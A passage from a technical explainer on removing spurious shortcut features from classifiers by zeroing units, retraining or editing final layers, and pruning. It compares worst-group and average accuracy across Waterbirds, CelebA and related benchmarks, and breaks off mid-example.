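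These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of what they had learned about birds probably came from there. The researchers therefore ran a similar test on networks that were not pretrained, using Dominoes images. The top half of each image showed an easy digit (0 or 1) as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the shortcut always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new linear classifier on the last hidden layer could still identify the harder digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicle, the most complex of the three. When the shortcut matched the label 95 or 99 per cent of the time, the new classifier could identify all three nearly as well as a network trained on the core feature alone.

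### Retraining on balanced groups

Kirichenko and colleagues based Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) on this finding. DFR fits a new final layer to equal numbers of held-out examples from each group and leaves all earlier weights unchanged. It is the main alternative to zeroing because it can reduce the weight on the shortcut without deleting a neuron.

In the toy classifier, *s* does not help predict the class on balanced data, so retraining lowers its weight from 1.5 to zero. Accuracy becomes 84.1 per cent in every group, the same as with zeroing. Retraining does better than zeroing when the units are entangled. The two rotated units, (*c* + *s*)/√2 and (*c* − *s*)/√2, add up to √2*c*, so giving them equal weights cancels the shortcut. Accuracy is again 84.1 per cent in every group, whereas zeroing reached at most 50 per cent in the worst group.

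| Data set | Worst group, original | Worst group, DFR | Average, original | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training set. The last two data sets contain text. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

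COAR greatly improved a similar Waterbirds network, to 83 per cent accuracy in the worst group, by zeroing filters and leaving the final layer unchanged. DFR's result suggests that the network could have done about ten points better. The old final layer may not account for the whole difference, because the two networks had different starting points and COAR may have chosen its filters imperfectly.

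DFR needs relatively few group labels. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced subset has only 532 images to fit a layer with 2,048 inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fit the layer to ten different random subsets and average the results. They also use ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero.

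DFR also switches units off in practice. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* reports that an average of 65 per cent of the new layer's weights were zero on Waterbirds and 96 per cent on ISIC. The layer had a single output, so a zero weight has the same effect as zeroing the unit. About 1,330 units were switched off on Waterbirds, and only about 80 remained in use on ISIC.

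Some of the units that dropped out on ISIC responded to the coloured patch or the edge of the image and hardly at all to the lesion. But some of the remaining units were entangled, responding to the centre of the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such units are. The accuracy of each group gives further reason to doubt that retraining removed the shortcut.

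| ISIC group | Original | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The original network missed malignant lesions about equally often with and without a patch. These errors probably came mainly from the shortage of malignant training images. Part of DFR's gain came from a general shift towards predicting "malignant", which lowered accuracy on benign images without a patch by 16.6 points. After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with a patch, which would not happen if the classifier ignored patches. The new layer may have learned to tell artificial patches from real ones, since the researchers had added every patch on a malignant image themselves.

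Retraining the last layer can also only partly offset biases learned in earlier layers. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it by shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 per cent by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. A network trained on such images from the start classifies by shape in 81.4 per cent of cases.

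### When zeroing can add to retraining

With plenty of group-balanced data, zeroing units before retraining cannot help, because the new layer could give those units a weight of zero anyway. It can also lower accuracy. Suppose one unit outputs *c* − 0.5*s* and another outputs *s*, where *s* is the shortcut. Retraining with both units on balanced data gives the second unit half the weight of the first, which cancels the shortcut. If the engineer zeroes the second unit first, retraining cannot remove the −0.5*s*, and majority accuracy stays at 69.1 per cent however long it lasts.

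Zeroing can help if balanced data are scarce, because it leaves fewer weights to estimate. It can also help if the retraining data contain the shortcut. In the toy model, retraining the final layer on the original training mix brings the weight on *s* back to about 1.47, unless the shortcut unit is kept at zero.

### Choosing units by the network's mistakes

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, retrain on the biased training data, so zeroing has a clear purpose in their method. It uses class labels but no group labels:

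1. Run held-out examples through the network, and separate those it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each class and each unit in the last hidden layer, calculate the median activation on the misclassified examples minus the median on the correct ones.
3. Zero every unit for which this score is positive in at least one class.
4. Retrain the final layer on training examples, drawing equally from each class, with those units still at zero.
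5. Repeat the process, and keep the version of the network with the largest sum of absolute scores.

For example, a unit that responds to water is active on landbirds that the network mistakes for waterbirds and mostly inactive on landbirds that it classifies correctly, so its score for landbirds is positive. Its score for waterbirds is negative, which makes it look useful. The units with the lowest scores for waterbirds responded to both water and features of the birds.

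A unit for a core feature can also get a positive score. Suppose the toy's shortcut unit outputs 0 or 2, its core unit outputs *c* + 5 (so that activations are practically never negative), and all four groups are equally common. Among examples with label −1, the shortcut unit's median activation is 2 on the misclassified ones and 0 on the correct ones. The core unit's medians are 4.4 and 3.6, because examples that look most like the other class are misclassified most often. Both scores are positive, so the default threshold of zero would remove both units, while a threshold of 1 would remove only the shortcut unit. A real network has many more units, so it may keep enough of the core ones, but a positive score is not good evidence that a unit carries the shortcut.

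Zheng and colleagues justify the score with a linear model in which the label *y* is a weighted sum of core inputs plus noise. The shortcut inputs are proportional to *y* with probability *p* and to −*y* otherwise, plus their own noise. The network has two linear layers and minimises squared error. Under these conditions, they derive that a unit's score depends only on how it responds to the shortcut. But they assume that a unit's core signal is the same on average for misclassified and correctly classified examples, which is false in the toy example.

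A second theorem states that zeroing followed by retraining brings the network closer to an unbiased one. Training on the biased data gives the shortcut a weight of

*z* = (2*p* − 1) × η²_core / (η²_core + η²_spu),

where η²_core and η²_spu are the variances of the two noise terms, and gives the core signal a weight of 1 − *z*. If *p* is 0.95 and the shortcut has almost no noise, these weights are 0.9 and 0.1. According to the proof, NeuronTune leaves the shortcut's weight at 0.9 and raises the core signal's weight to about 0.9 as well.

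That would be only a small improvement. In a minority example, the core signal would contribute about 0.9*y* and the shortcut about −0.9*y*, so the network would do no better than chance. The theorem therefore cannot explain a worst-group accuracy above 90 per cent.

The theory also assumes that every unit responds about equally to the core signal and the shortcut. If so, any weighted sum of the units does too, and the original network could not have had weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The assumption and those weights might be compatible if large weights amplify small differences between units. The case for NeuronTune rests on its experiments rather than on this theory.

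### What zeroing added in the experiments

The experiments include a useful control, which retrains the final layer in the same way but leaves all units active.

| Data set | Worst group, original | Retrained without zeroing | Zeroed and retrained | Average, original → zeroed and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 97.3% → 94.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% | 95.6% → 92.0% |
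| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 82.4% → 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% → 89.2% |

Zeroing added 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA. On CivilComments it added less than one point, because class-balanced retraining had already produced nearly all of the gain. These differences are good evidence that zeroing can keep a retrained layer from relearning the shortcut. But Zheng and colleagues report no result for zeroing with the original last layer, so their experiments don't show how well zeroing works alone.

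The results depend heavily on the choice of held-out data. When the researchers scored units on training images instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.0 per cent, lower than with no zeroing. A network that fits almost all its training images makes few mistakes on them to learn from. The Waterbirds validation set produces many informative mistakes because it shows half the birds on the wrong background. An engineer with only biased data would have fewer. CelebA is the more realistic test because its validation set has nearly the same mix of groups as its training set.

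Zheng and colleagues also tried retraining the last layer on half of the validation set and scoring units on the other half. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 87.3 per cent on CelebA, compared with 92.4 and 87.0 per cent for DFR, which used group labels. Zeroing may have contributed little to the Waterbirds result, because sampling equally from the two classes of that validation set also balances the groups. Sampling this way does not balance the groups on CelebA, where the same retraining without zeroing gave only 73.0 per cent, so zeroing roughly made up for the missing group labels there.

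Researchers can also use the network's mistakes to choose examples for retraining the last layer, instead of units to zero. Ghaznavi et al. (2025), in *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, use the original network's losses to assemble a less imbalanced retraining set. They report competitive worst-group accuracy without group labels, so zeroing units isn't the only way to avoid labelling groups.

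### Suppressing units part of the way

An engineer can multiply a unit's activation by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of zeroing it. Zheng and colleagues tried this on CelebA and again retrained on half of the validation set. The table compares their results with those of the toy classifier, both with its original final layer and after retraining on the biased mix.

| Factor | Toy, original layer: minority / majority | Toy, retrained: minority | CelebA, retrained: worst group | CelebA, retrained: average |
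|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% / 84.1% | 84.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| 0.2 | 75.8% / 90.3% | 31.8% | 71.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.4 | 65.5% / 94.5% | 31.8% | 72.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.6 | 54.0% / 97.1% | 31.8% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% / 98.6% | 31.8% | 73.1% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% / 99.4% | 31.8% | 73.0% | 93.9% |

On CelebA, only multiplying activations by zero helped. Zheng and colleagues explain that the retrained layer can adjust its weights to use whatever signal remains. If a unit's activation shrinks to a fifth, a linear layer can fully restore its contribution with a weight five times as large, but no weight can restore an activation that is always zero.

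The flat results from 0.2 to 1 fit this explanation. They are also a fairly demanding test of it, because suppression slows the recovery. With a factor of 0.2, the weight's gradient is a fifth as large and each change in the weight has a fifth of its usual effect on the score, so the unit's contribution recovers 25 times more slowly under plain gradient descent. If retraining had stopped too early, the worst group should have done better at 0.2 than at 0.8, but it didn't.

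A more direct test would be to suppress the same units and keep the original final layer. The toy model predicts a gradual trade-off then. With a factor of 0.2, its score is *c* + 0.3*s*, which keeps most of the benefit to the minority and hurts the majority less than full zeroing does. So the CelebA result is no reason to avoid partial suppression in a network whose weights stay fixed, where the factor can be adjusted to control the trade-off.

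### Zeroing a unit for one class at a time

A unit has a separate outgoing weight for each class, so an engineer can cut it off from one class but not the others. *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) does this with a method called EvA, which sets a chosen share of each class's weights to zero, keeps them at zero, and retrains the remaining weights of the final layer.

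EvA chooses the weights in one of two ways. If unbiased images are available, EvA-C removes the units whose activation distributions differ most between training images and unbiased images of the same class. If they aren't, EvA-E removes the units that contribute most to the correct class's score on training images. It gives more importance to confident predictions, on the assumption that shortcuts tend to dominate them because shortcuts are easier to learn than core features.

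In the toy example, that reasoning holds when the shortcut matches the label 95 per cent of the time, but not at 90 per cent. For label +1, the core unit contributes 1 to the score on average. With a 95 per cent match, the best weight on the shortcut is 1.47 and its average contribution is 1.47 × 0.9 = 1.32, so EvA-E would remove the shortcut first. With a 90 per cent match, the best weight is 1.10 and the contribution is 1.10 × 0.8 = 0.88, so EvA-E would remove the core unit first.

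He and colleagues compared both versions with DFR on a ResNet-18. BAR is a set of photographs of six activities, such as climbing and fishing, whose backgrounds differ between training and testing.

| Method | Retrains the last layer on | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, group-balanced | BAR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 63.7% | 70.3% | 60.5% |
| EvA-E | biased training data | 81.3% | 90.5% | 73.7% |
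| DFR | held-out data | 83.3% | 90.9% | 83.2% |
| EvA-C | held-out data | 86.7% | 91.3% | 89.4% |

EvA-C and DFR retrain on the same kind of data, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of what zeroing adds. EvA-C scores 3.4 points higher on Waterbirds, 0.4 higher on CelebA and 6.2 higher on BAR. Its advantage on BAR grew when there was less unbiased data, as one would expect if zeroing helps mainly by leaving fewer weights to estimate.

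Class-by-class zeroing restricts the retrained network only when a unit loses its connection to at least two classes. Decisions depend only on differences between class scores, so adding the same number to a unit's weights for every class changes nothing. Retraining can therefore make up for a single zero by adjusting the unit's weights for the other classes. On BAR, few units lost their connections to both classes in any given pair, yet class-by-class zeroing worked better than removing the same units for every class. Part of EvA's benefit may therefore come from the weights zeroing gives retraining to start from, rather than from the restriction it imposes.

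The same point may help explain why EvA fails when it zeroes too many weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose slowly with the share of zeroed weights, then fell sharply beyond about 50 per cent for EvA-E and 60 per cent for EvA-C. He and colleagues suggest that the zeroing had begun to remove core features. With two classes, the two sets of zeros must also overlap beyond 50 per cent, so some units no longer affect the decision.

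### Masking many weights or changing one

PRUSC, from Le and colleagues' *Out of Spuriousity*, looks for a smaller network inside the trained one by removing individual connections in all the hidden layers. Each of these weights gets a trainable number that determines how likely the weight is to be kept. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the weights frozen. The loss includes the usual classification loss and a penalty on the sum of the numbers, which removes connections the task doesn't need.

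PRUSC uses clusters in the last hidden layer to distinguish shortcuts from core features, since a penalty on size alone would not separate them. In a CelebA network trained to recognise blond hair, automatic clustering tended to group faces by traits such as gender, youth or a beard, even though the network had no labels for these traits. PRUSC adds a second loss that pulls images of the same class together and breaks up these clusters, so it needs no group labels. Le and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than any other method without group labels on CelebA, ISIC and Waterbirds. The approach assumes that the clusters follow shortcuts. If a cluster reflects a real subtype of the class, such as gulls among the waterbirds, breaking it up could remove useful information.

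At the other extreme, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues change one weight per class in the final layer, without retraining any of the network they repair (*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, 2025). To find the weight, they train the last layer of a copy of the network to recognise the shortcut, for example to tell water from land. They then use a score based on activations and gradients to pick the connection that matters most for this, and change the corresponding weight in the original network.

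The new value isn't zero. If *w* is the old weight and *W* is the sum of the squares of all the weights for that class, the full edit replaces *w* with

−(*W* − *w*² + 1) / *w*.

With *W* = 4 and *w* = 0.5, for example, the new weight would be −9.5. Hakemi and colleagues move the weight only part of the way to the new value, about 13 per cent on Waterbirds and 65 per cent on CelebA. At 13 per cent, the weight in this example would become −0.80. The edit therefore reverses the unit's influence, and the unit can cancel what other units contribute.

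Retraining the last layer has an advantage over zeroing when the shortcut is redundant, because it can give one unit a weight that cancels the others. In a toy model where ten units shared the shortcut equally, zeroing one raised minority accuracy only to 36.3 per cent. Changing that unit's weight from 0.15 to −1.35 cancelled the other nine exactly and brought accuracy to 84.1 per cent in every group. But the cancellation works only as long as all ten units respond to a background in the same way. If a new kind of background activates the other nine but not the edited one, nearly the whole shortcut returns.

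Hakemi and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3 to 93.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 48.8 to 84.9 per cent on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is as good as DFR's and supports premise 3, because every other weight in the final layer kept its old value. The method needs no retraining, but the engineer has to know the shortcut in advance, have labelled examples of it, and use the accuracy in each group to decide how far to change the weight. For CelebA, the researchers trained the copy on 202,599 images, the size of the entire data set, including the test images. They used gender labels, not hair colour labels, so the effect on the result may be small, but a stricter test would keep those images out.

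## The effect on average accuracy

Zeroing a shortcut neuron usually raises accuracy on minority groups and lowers it on majority groups, because majority examples lose a cue that pointed to the right answer. Average accuracy can therefore rise or fall, depending on each group's share of the test set.

### The cost formula

Let *q* be the minority groups' share of the test set. If accuracy is *M* in the majority groups and *m* in the minority groups, average accuracy is (1 − *q*)*M* + *qm*. Subtracting the value before zeroing from the value after gives

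change in average = (1 − *q*) × majority change + *q* × minority change.

In the toy classifier, which computes *c* + 1.5*s*, zeroing the shortcut lowers majority accuracy by 15.2 points and raises minority accuracy by 53.3. With *q* at 5 per cent, as in the training data, the average falls from 96.0 to 84.1 per cent. With *q* at 50 per cent, it rises from 65.1 to 84.1. The average stays the same at the break-even share,

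*q* = majority loss / (majority loss + minority gain) = 15.2 / (15.2 + 53.3),

or about 22 per cent.

At the break-even share, zeroing the weight on *s* gives the same accuracy as leaving it at 1.5. Reducing it to 0.63 would give 88.1 per cent, four points more than either. An engineer who expects a mix of this kind would do better to weaken the shortcut than to remove it.

When *q* is small, the minority gain must be many times the majority loss to offset it. If *q* is 5 per cent, a one-point loss in the majority groups cancels a 19-point gain in the minority groups. Blond men make up only 0.9 per cent of the CelebA test set, so a one-point loss across the other three groups would outweigh a rise in accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent among blond men.

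Average accuracy can hide damage just as easily when the affected class is a small share of the test data. Shah and colleagues zeroed eight filters in an ImageNet network to remove what it had learned about the class "chain-link fence". Accuracy on that class fell from 66 to 20 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. If the 1,000 classes are equally common, a 46-point loss in one of them lowers the average by about 0.05 points.

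### When the average has to fall

No edit can raise average accuracy on the training distribution if the classifier is already optimal for it. If the more probable of two classes has probability *p* given an input, an optimal classifier predicts that class and is right with probability *p*. If an edit changes the prediction, the new prediction is right with probability 1 − *p*, so expected accuracy on that input falls by 2*p* − 1, which is never negative. The drop in average accuracy is the mean of these losses over all inputs, with zero for inputs whose predictions don't change.

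In the toy example, when *s* = +1, the original classifier predicts +1 if *c* is above −1.5, while the zeroed one does so only if *c* is above 0. At *c* = −1, the label is +1 in 72 per cent of training cases, so switching the prediction to −1 lowers accuracy on those inputs from 72 to 28 per cent. Because the original weight of 1.5 on *s* is close to the best value of 1.47, zeroing lowers expected accuracy at almost every value of *c* where it changes the prediction.

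Real networks are not optimal for their training distribution, because they learn from a limited sample and a strong shortcut slows down the learning of core features. Suppose the core signal's noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 1, but the classifier still gave *s* a weight of 1.5. It would score almost 100 per cent in the majority groups, 10.6 per cent in the minority groups and 95.5 per cent on average in the training mix. Zeroing *s* would bring accuracy to 99.4 per cent in every group, so the average would rise even though the majority groups would lose about half a point. The best weight for average accuracy on such data is only 0.24, so the classifier had relied on the shortcut far too much.

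Sagawa and colleagues improved both average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, although they did so by changing how the model was trained. Their method, group DRO, puts more emphasis during training on whichever groups have the highest loss. With a heavy penalty on large weights, ordinary training gave 95.7 per cent average accuracy and 21.3 per cent in the worst group. Group DRO with the same penalty gave 96.6 and 84.6 per cent. An adjustment that favoured small groups then raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 per cent but lowered the average to 93.7.

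Ordinary training favours the majority groups instead, because they have more influence on the average loss, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out.

### Reading the published averages

Reported average accuracy on Waterbirds can differ by ten points between two similar networks. Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3 per cent for a network with 60.0 per cent accuracy in its worst group, while Shah and colleagues report 87 per cent for one with 64 per cent. Most of the difference arises because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, so minority images count for 5 per cent of their average instead of half.

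The way the groups are weighted can change average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99 per cent of landbirds on land, 80 per cent of landbirds on water, 62 per cent of waterbirds on land and 95 per cent of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy over the test images is 87.1 per cent. Weighting the same four accuracies by each group's share of the training images gives 97.0 per cent.

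Papers don't always specify how they weight the groups when averaging accuracy, but readers can sometimes infer this from the results. Zheng and colleagues report that the original Waterbirds network had an accuracy of 72.6 per cent on its worst group and 97.3 per cent on average. Even the smallest groups each contain 11 per cent of the test images, so with that worst-group accuracy, a plain average over the test set could not be above 97.0 per cent. They must have used weights closer to the group proportions in the training set. This is less of a problem for CelebA, because its official test set keeps the correlation between gender and hair colour.

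| Study and data | Worst group | Average | What the average counts | Retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Waterbirds | 64% → 83% | 87% → no fall | Test images, half minority | No |
| Shah and colleagues, CelebA | 47% → 85% | 96% → about 91% | Test images, close to training mix | No |
| Ghorbani and Zou, PPB faces | 54.7% → 81.9% (Black women) | 84.9% → 91.7% | Four groups equally | No |
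| *Sparse Feature Circuits*, 55 neurons | 24.4% → 41.5% | 61.9% → 75.5% | Four groups equally | No |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits*, 55 features judged irrelevant | 24.4% → 76.0% | 61.9% → 88.5% | Four groups equally | No, but added autoencoders |
| Ahsan and colleagues, Waterbirds | 67.9% → 83.3% | 82.7% → 90.8% | Four groups equally | No, but added an autoencoder |
| Zheng and colleagues, Waterbirds | 72.6% → 92.2% | 97.3% → 94.4% | Close to training mix | Last layer |
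| Zheng and colleagues, CelebA | 47.2% → 83.1% | 95.6% → 92.0% | Close to training mix | Last layer |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% | Training mix | Last layer, no chosen units zeroed |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% | Training mix | Last layer, no chosen units zeroed |

The averages that count groups equally, or that give minority images half the weight, all rose or held steady, while those weighted close to the training mix all fell by about 3 to 5 points. Whether a study reports a drop in average accuracy therefore depends more on how it weights the average than on whether it retrained any part of the model.

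Shah and colleagues' Waterbirds result is the easiest to misread. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by at least 19 points, which adds 2.1 points to the test average. Accuracy on landbirds on land could therefore have fallen by 5.4 points without lowering that average. If the groups were weighted by their shares of the training data, these changes would lower the average by 3.7 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but a repair that made the network more likely to predict "waterbird" would produce this pattern, and an unchanged average on the balanced test set could not rule it out.

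On CelebA, accuracy on the 180 blond men in the test set rose by 38 points, which is about 68 more correct answers. Average accuracy over all 19,962 test images fell by five points, which is about 1,000 fewer correct answers. The repaired network therefore made roughly 1,070 more errors on images of people other than blond men. That could be worthwhile if failing a whole group is unacceptable, but not if every error matters equally.

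Zheng and colleagues' CelebA results separate the effect of zeroing from the effect of retraining. Retraining the last layer on validation images lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points with all units active, and by another 3.6 points with the selected units set to zero.

### How much of the cost is avoidable

Networks with similar worst-group accuracy can have quite different average accuracy. On CelebA, group DRO reached 88.9 per cent in the worst group and 92.9 per cent on average, only 2.0 points below the average of the ordinarily trained network that Sagawa and colleagues compared it with. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison table, another training method, Correct-N-Contrast, has almost the same worst-group accuracy, 88.8 per cent, but an average of 89.9. Because the two methods are about equally robust, robustness itself can't explain the three-point difference. Some of the five points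 lost in the COAR repair were therefore probably avoidable, although the networks being compared did not start from exactly the same accuracy.

Part of the loss in average accuracy comes from the core features. Zheng and colleagues attribute the trade-off in their method mainly to examples that share a shortcut but belong to different classes and are hard to separate in the last hidden layer. For a simple model with normally distributed features, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) divides worst-group error into a term for the shortcut and a term for the core features. Zeroing can reduce the shortcut term, but it cannot improve the core features, and it makes them worse if the zeroed units also encode them. If zeroing *s* in the toy example also raised the core signal's noise from 1 to 1.25, accuracy would be 78.8 per cent in every group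 instead of 84.1.

Average accuracy also depends on which units are removed. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 to protect it against images altered to fool it. Removing 16 filters chosen by Shapley value reduced the attacks' success as much as removing 20 chosen by conductance, but removing the conductance filters lowered accuracy on unaltered images much more, to 53.2 per cent.

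Removing a shortcut can also lower average accuracy even when the core features determine the answer perfectly and remain intact. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, attribute this drop to how training chooses among weights that fit the data equally well. They study linear models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and assume training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

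Suppose the target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. With it, they are 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The model with the shortcut therefore predicts *z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, which is correct for every input. This is luck, because *z*₂ never varied in training. If the shortcut had been *z*₁ − 2*z*₂, the model would have given *z*₂ the wrong sign, and removing the shortcut would have helped.

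Khani and Liang compare models trained with and without the shortcut, which makes removal look better than zeroing after training would. If an engineer zeroes the weight on *s* in the example and changes nothing else, the model predicts *z*₁, so it gives 1 on its own training example, where the answer is 2. Training had moved half of the weight on *z*₁ to the shortcut, and only retraining can move it back.

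They also prove that the relationship between the shortcut and the label is generally not enough to predict whether removing the shortcut will help. Removal can increase error even when the shortcut and label are independent in both the training and test data. The effect depends on which features vary in the test group but not in training, so it can differ greatly between groups.

Their experiments with small neural networks show the same unevenness. One network predicted from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and a separate input for earrings served as the shortcut. The last column shows each group's change in accuracy multiplied by the group's share.

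| Group | Share of test set | With earring input | Without it | Effect on average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | −1.77 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | −1.72 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | +1.61 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | +0.88 |

The effects add up to a fall of 1.0 percentage point, which matches the reported drop from 83.5 to 82.5 per cent. The minority groups make up 32 per cent of this test set, below the 40 per cent at which average accuracy would not change. The experiment removed only the separate input, so the network could still detect earrings in the photographs.

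Some of this loss in accuracy comes from a shortage of data. The network had only 1,000 labelled images, and in a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the gap between the two models narrowed as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also used the model that had the shortcut to label 50,000 unlabelled images, then trained a new model on them without the shortcut. This recovered 0.7 of the lost point on the lipstick task and the whole loss on the digits.

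Retraining without one shortcut can also strengthen another. In a linear example with two shortcuts, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. On the lipstick task, a network with a hair-colour input removed correctly classified 33.3 per cent of people wearing only earrings, compared with 37.0 per cent for a network that kept the input. This shift can occur if a network is retrained after zeroing, but not if all other weights stay fixed.

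### Pruning for compression

Engineers also set weights to zero to make networks smaller and faster, and this often lowers accuracy on rare groups. The usual method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, without checking how they affect any particular group. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights could have similar overall accuracy but behave quite differently on a small subset of images.

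In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested pruning on CelebA hair colour classification, training 30 ResNet-18 networks at each pruning level. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent. But the rate at which the networks misclassified men as blond rose by 50 per cent of its original value, compared with 6 per cent for women.

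Relative changes exaggerate that contrast, because the starting rate for men was only 0.93 per cent and rose by less than half a point. Accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates, fell more for people who were blond, from 37.4 to 32.1 per cent for men and from 80.9 to 73.2 per cent for women. When groups are weighted by their share of the test set, blond women account for nearly three quarters of the fall in average accuracy. Pruning therefore mainly reduced accuracy on the rarer class, including its worst group, and did not especially reduce it for the group where the shortcut misleads.

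This pruning happened gradually during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to zeroing after training in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They removed either the smallest weights or random ones from networks already trained on images of chest X-rays and skin lesions, and did not retrain them. They also tried two methods that prune before training. With all four methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and more severely on rare diseases than on common ones.

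On CelebA, targeted zeroing with COAR raised worst-group accuracy, while pruning for compression lowered it. Pruning reduced average accuracy less, however, so an engineer who looked only at the average would prefer the pruned network.

### Choosing how many units to zero

Most methods rank the units and then try zeroing different numbers of them. If an engineer picks the number, *k*, that does best on the same images used for the final result, the result will be too high, because each measured accuracy is partly luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. For 180 blond men and a true accuracy of 85 per cent, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 20 equally good versions of the model would appear about five points better than it is. The versions share images and most of their units, so the actual bias is smaller.

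Shah and colleagues avoided this by using a validation set, but the balanced Waterbirds validation set makes the choice unusually easy. If a set of the same size had the same mix of groups as the training data, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and the standard error for an accuracy of 80 per cent in that group would rise from 3.5 to 10.7 points. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the data set, warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier on a skewed validation set.

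Choosing *k* for worst-group accuracy alone can also make zeroing seem to lower average accuracy more than it has to. In the toy example with ten identical shortcut units, zeroing five raises minority accuracy by 29 points and lowers average accuracy in the training mix by 1.8 points. Zeroing the other five raises minority accuracy by another 24 points but lowers the average by another 10.1. Reporting both accuracies for every *k* is more useful than reporting only the result for all ten, because it shows readers that they can get more than half of the minority gain with a much smaller loss in average accuracy.

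Random controls would help explain both the gain in worst-group accuracy and the drop in average accuracy. The engineer zeroes many random sets of units, each with the same number from each layer as the chosen set, and records both accuracies each time. If the random sets help the worst group as much as the chosen set does, the ranking contributed nothing. If they lower average accuracy as much, the drop comes from general damage to the network rather than from losing the shortcut. To account for tuning, the engineer should also choose the best *k* for each random ranking, as for the real one.

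Shah and colleagues describe no such control for Waterbirds or CelebA. But their CelebA repair removed only 26 filters, almost the same proportion as the 20 random filters that Ghorbani and Zou removed from Inception-v3 without affecting its accuracy. The networks and replacement values differ, but general damage is unlikely to explain a five-point fall from removing so few filters. More likely, those particular filters helped the network classify the other groups, either through the shortcut or by keeping the balance between "blond" and "non-blond".

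## Cues that are shortcuts in one task and needed in another

A unit that responds to water misleads a bird classifier, but the same unit is necessary in a network that also has to recognise lakes. Permanent zeroing is safe only if no other class and no other use of the network depends on the unit. With two types of bird and two backgrounds, an engineer can check all four groups. In a network with 1,000 classes, or a language model that people use for thousands of purposes, damage is much easier to miss. When Shah and colleagues edited an ImageNet network, accuracy on chain-link fences fell by 46 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

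An engineer can limit the damage by zeroing the unit only for one task, only for one class, or only on inputs where the shortcut is active.

### A lake among the birds

Suppose a classifier has to choose between "waterbird", "landbird" and "lake". One unit in its last hidden layer has an activation of 2 when the image shows water and 0 otherwise. Its weights are 0.9 for "waterbird", −0.3 for "landbird" and 1.5 for "lake", so water adds 1.8, −0.6 and 3.0 to the three scores. All the other units together give these scores:

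| Image | Waterbird | Landbird | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 2.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
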